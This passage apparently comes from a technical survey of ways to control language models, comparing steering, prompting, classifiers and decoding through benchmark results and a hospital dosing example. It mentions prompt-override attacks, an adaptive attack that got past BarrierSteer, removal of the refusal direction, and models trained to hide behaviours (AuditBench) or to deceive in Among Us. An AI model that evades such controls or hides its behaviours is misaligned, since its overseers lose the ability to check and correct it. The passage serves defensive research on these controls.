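The benchmark by Xu and colleagues, SteerEval, helps explain why steering does well in some tests and badly in others. It covers personality, sentiment and language features, and its score, from 0 to 4, is again a harmonic mean of a language model's ratings. These are the averages over the three domains for Gemma 2 9B:

| Method | Broad intent | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
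|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt without examples | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Difference of means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| RePS, a trained steering vector | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

(The paper's text gives slightly different averages, including the 2.76 and 0.07 for the difference of means.)

Steering matches prompting on broad intents. Almost all of its drop in performance comes at the last, most specific step, where a difference-of-means vector does no better than the unsteered model. Training the vector recovers part of that loss, probably because training can directly raise the probability of a particular word, while averaging over many texts weakens that word's influence on the vector.

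Xu and colleagues did not test safety-critical domains or multi-turn conversations. If the pattern carries over, steering would work better for making a model generally cautious about doses than for enforcing one patient's 500 mg limit.

### Effects on other safety behaviours

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, steered three small models to change refusal, hallucination or bias, and then measured everything else, using 18 datasets in all. Their score for the intended effect is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves:

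effectiveness = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

If 80% of answers were free of hallucination and steering raises that to 90%, the effectiveness is 0.5. When there are several datasets, their scores are averaged. Entanglement measures unintended changes as the square root of the average squared change in the other behaviours. Squaring removes the sign, so a model that becomes less sycophantic scores as badly as one that becomes more sycophantic by the same amount. A developer has to look at the separate results to see which way each behaviour changed.

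Reasoning changed by less than 2%, while social behaviours such as sycophancy changed most, with losses of up to 76%. Steering against hallucination made Gemma 2 2B agree with more left-wing political opinions and Llama 3.1 8B with more right-wing ones.

When Siu and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B to be more faithful to the text in its prompt, the model became more willing to answer harmful requests and much more biased. This happened even with conditional steering, which usually reduced such side effects. A hospital that steered its assistant to follow patients' records could unintentionally make it more willing to answer harmful requests.

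The benchmark provides little evidence about steering as a defence against harmful requests. For refusal, Siu and colleagues tested only removing the refusal direction, because adding it makes models refuse everything. AlphaSteer is designed to avoid that problem, but it is not among the five methods tested.

### One strength for every condition

A hospital would set the steering strength once, and patients would then write whatever they liked. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, imitate this by choosing one strength for each method on separate data and keeping it fixed. A method passes the control test if it reliably shifts the model towards the target answer on multiple-choice questions, and the utility test if general abilities survive. For the stress test, they change the prompt's role, template or encoding and compute

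retention = (probability of the target answer under stress) / (probability without stress)

The worst retention decides the result.

Contrastive activation addition and inference-time intervention both failed the control test for refusal on each of four models. Of the eight combinations of method and model, four passed the utility test and only one passed the stress test.

Steering held up better under stress than the worst results suggest. In all eight cases, retention was lowest when the prompts were in a different encoding. The probability of the target answer then fell to between 0.46 and 0.51, about the same as guessing between two options. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and have at most 13 billion parameters, so they may have been unable to read the encoded questions. Changing the role or template never lowered the probability by more than 0.05, and sometimes raised it.

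Dividing by the unstressed score also favors weak control. The only combination that passed, contrastive activation addition on Gemma 7B, had the lowest unstressed probability of the eight. Under stress, that probability fell from 0.58 to 0.48, a retention of 0.83. With the same method, Llama 2 7B fell from 0.77 to 0.51 and failed with a retention of 0.66, although it still chose the target answer more often than Gemma did. The failures on the control test are more worrying because they occurred without stress.

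### When the prompt is hostile

In most of these tests, nobody is trying to stop the method from working. The targets are also mostly things to add, such as mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, whereas a safety constraint usually forbids something that users may badly want.

Attacks could change the ranking. Prompting leads because models follow instructions, but attackers rely on this too. The hospital's instruction and the attacker's are in the same text, and the model may follow either. A steering vector is not in the text, so a user cannot cancel it with another instruction. However, the user's words still affect the hidden states to which the software adds the vector, which may be how the adaptive attack often got past BarrierSteer.

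Herbster and colleagues attribute much of steering's poor results in earlier comparisons to unsuitable training examples and a badly chosen layer. Their own tests used malicious system prompts and models of 70 and 27 billion parameters, much larger than those in the benchmarks.

They also tested their honesty direction on dishonesty that did not come from an instruction to lie. In the game *Among Us*, two players are impostors who win by deceiving the rest. Steering the impostors towards honesty raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95% with the target rule and to 80% with the mirror rule. In AuditBench, an investigator tries to uncover behaviours that models have learned to hide. The investigator found 80% to 90% of them with honesty steering, compared with about 40% with the benchmark's own version of this tool.

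These results are strong, and they concern the kind of broad trait on which steering also did well in SteerEval. They do not establish that steering beats prompting under attack, because Herbster and colleagues compared the steered model with the same model under an honest or a malicious system prompt. They did not test adding a corrective instruction to the malicious prompt, or rewriting the malicious prompts to get around the steering.

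### The families side by side

No benchmark covers all the families, so the next table draws on the separate tests described earlier. The delays come from different machines and models, so only their rough sizes can be compared.

| Family | Access needed | When it acts | Added delay | What it guarantees | Changing a rule | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Ordinary use | Before generation | A few more tokens to read | Nothing | A minute | Other text in the prompt overrides them |
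| Training | The weights | Before release | None, unless the model reasons first | At most an average over similar prompts | Another training run | Later fine-tuning weakens it |
| Classifiers | The text, or hidden states for a probe | Before, during or after generation | Almost none for a probe, tens of milliseconds or more for a separate model | Nothing for unfamiliar text | Minutes if the policy is an input, otherwise retraining | Misses on unfamiliar text, and false alarms when harm is rare |
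| Exact decoding rules | Next-token probabilities | Before each token | From a saving to about twice the time per token | The form of every completed output | Minutes | The output is legal but wrong |
| Guided decoding | Next-token probabilities, often hidden states | At each token | Little if the first candidate passes, seconds if many fail | An average rate, if new data resemble the calibration data | A new threshold needs recalibration, a new kind of harm a new scorer | The scorer is wrong, or no candidate passes |
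| Latent steering | Hidden states | Inside the model, usually at each token | Very little | Nothing | Strength at once, a new direction after collecting examples | Side effects, and no grip on exact wording |
| Latent control | Hidden states | Inside the model, at each token | From a few additions to milliseconds per corrected token | A probe's score of the hidden state, in LiSeCo's case | Threshold at once, a new attribute needs a new probe | The state is permitted but the text is harmful |

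Some providers of closed models let users enforce exact rules on the output, as OpenAI does for JSON, so a hospital that rents its model can sometimes use more than instructions and text classifiers.

### Combining methods

A deployed system will normally use several of these methods at once. Suppose two checks each miss 5% of dangerous answers. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.25%. If they miss the same answers, the second check adds nothing and both miss 5%. In between, for two checks with the same miss rate m,

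joint miss rate = m² + ρ · m(1 − m)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of only 0.1 raises the joint rate from 0.25% to about 0.73%, and 0.3 raises it to about 1.7%.

When either of two checks can block an answer, independent checks raise more false alarms than identical ones. If each check wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, independent checks block 1.99% of them and identical checks block 1%. If both checks must agree to block an answer, as in a two-stage classifier, independent checks block fewer safe answers than identical ones but let more unsafe answers through.

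Heyman and Vandeputte measured how often models followed formatting instructions with only a prompt, with only per-token steering of one layer, and with both. If the two methods failed independently, the failure rate with both would be the product of their separate failure rates.

| Model | Prompt fails | Steering fails | Product | Both together fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | 27.5% | 37.2% | 10.2% | 10.2% |
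| Gemma 2 2B | 33.2% | 45.1% | 15.0% | 16.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 38.2% | 37.3% | 14.2% | 14.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.3% | 33.9% | 4.8% | 6.9% |

The surprisingly close match doesn't prove that the two methods fail independently. Prompting and steering both act on the same response, so together they can succeed where each alone would fail, or interfere with each other. With another version of the method, which steers all layers, the product for Gemma 2 9B is 4.0%, but the measured failure rate was 12.4%. Coherence also fell in all four combinations in the table, by six points out of 100 on Mistral 7B. Nobody searched, as an attacker would, for inputs on which both methods fail.

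Control methods can also interfere with one another. A probe trained on unmodified hidden states may misclassify steered ones, so a hospital that adds steering to a system with a probe should recalibrate the probe on the combined system.

Checks are more likely to fail independently if they use different information. Two language models with similar training data may well make the same mistake on a misleading phrase. A program that compares the dose field with the liver patient's record is unaffected by phrasing, but it checks only the number. If the answer includes advice to take an extra tablet "when the pain is bad", only the classifier can catch it, so the chance of missing it is the classifier's own 5% miss rate.

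The hospital can measure how much the two checks' misses overlap by giving both the same dangerous answers. Out of 1,000, a check with a 5% miss rate lets through about 50, and the hospital can count how many of those the other check catches. If it catches all of them, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the joint miss rate. Lowering that bound to 0.25%, the rate expected if the two checks miss independently, would take about 1,200 dangerous answers with no joint misses.
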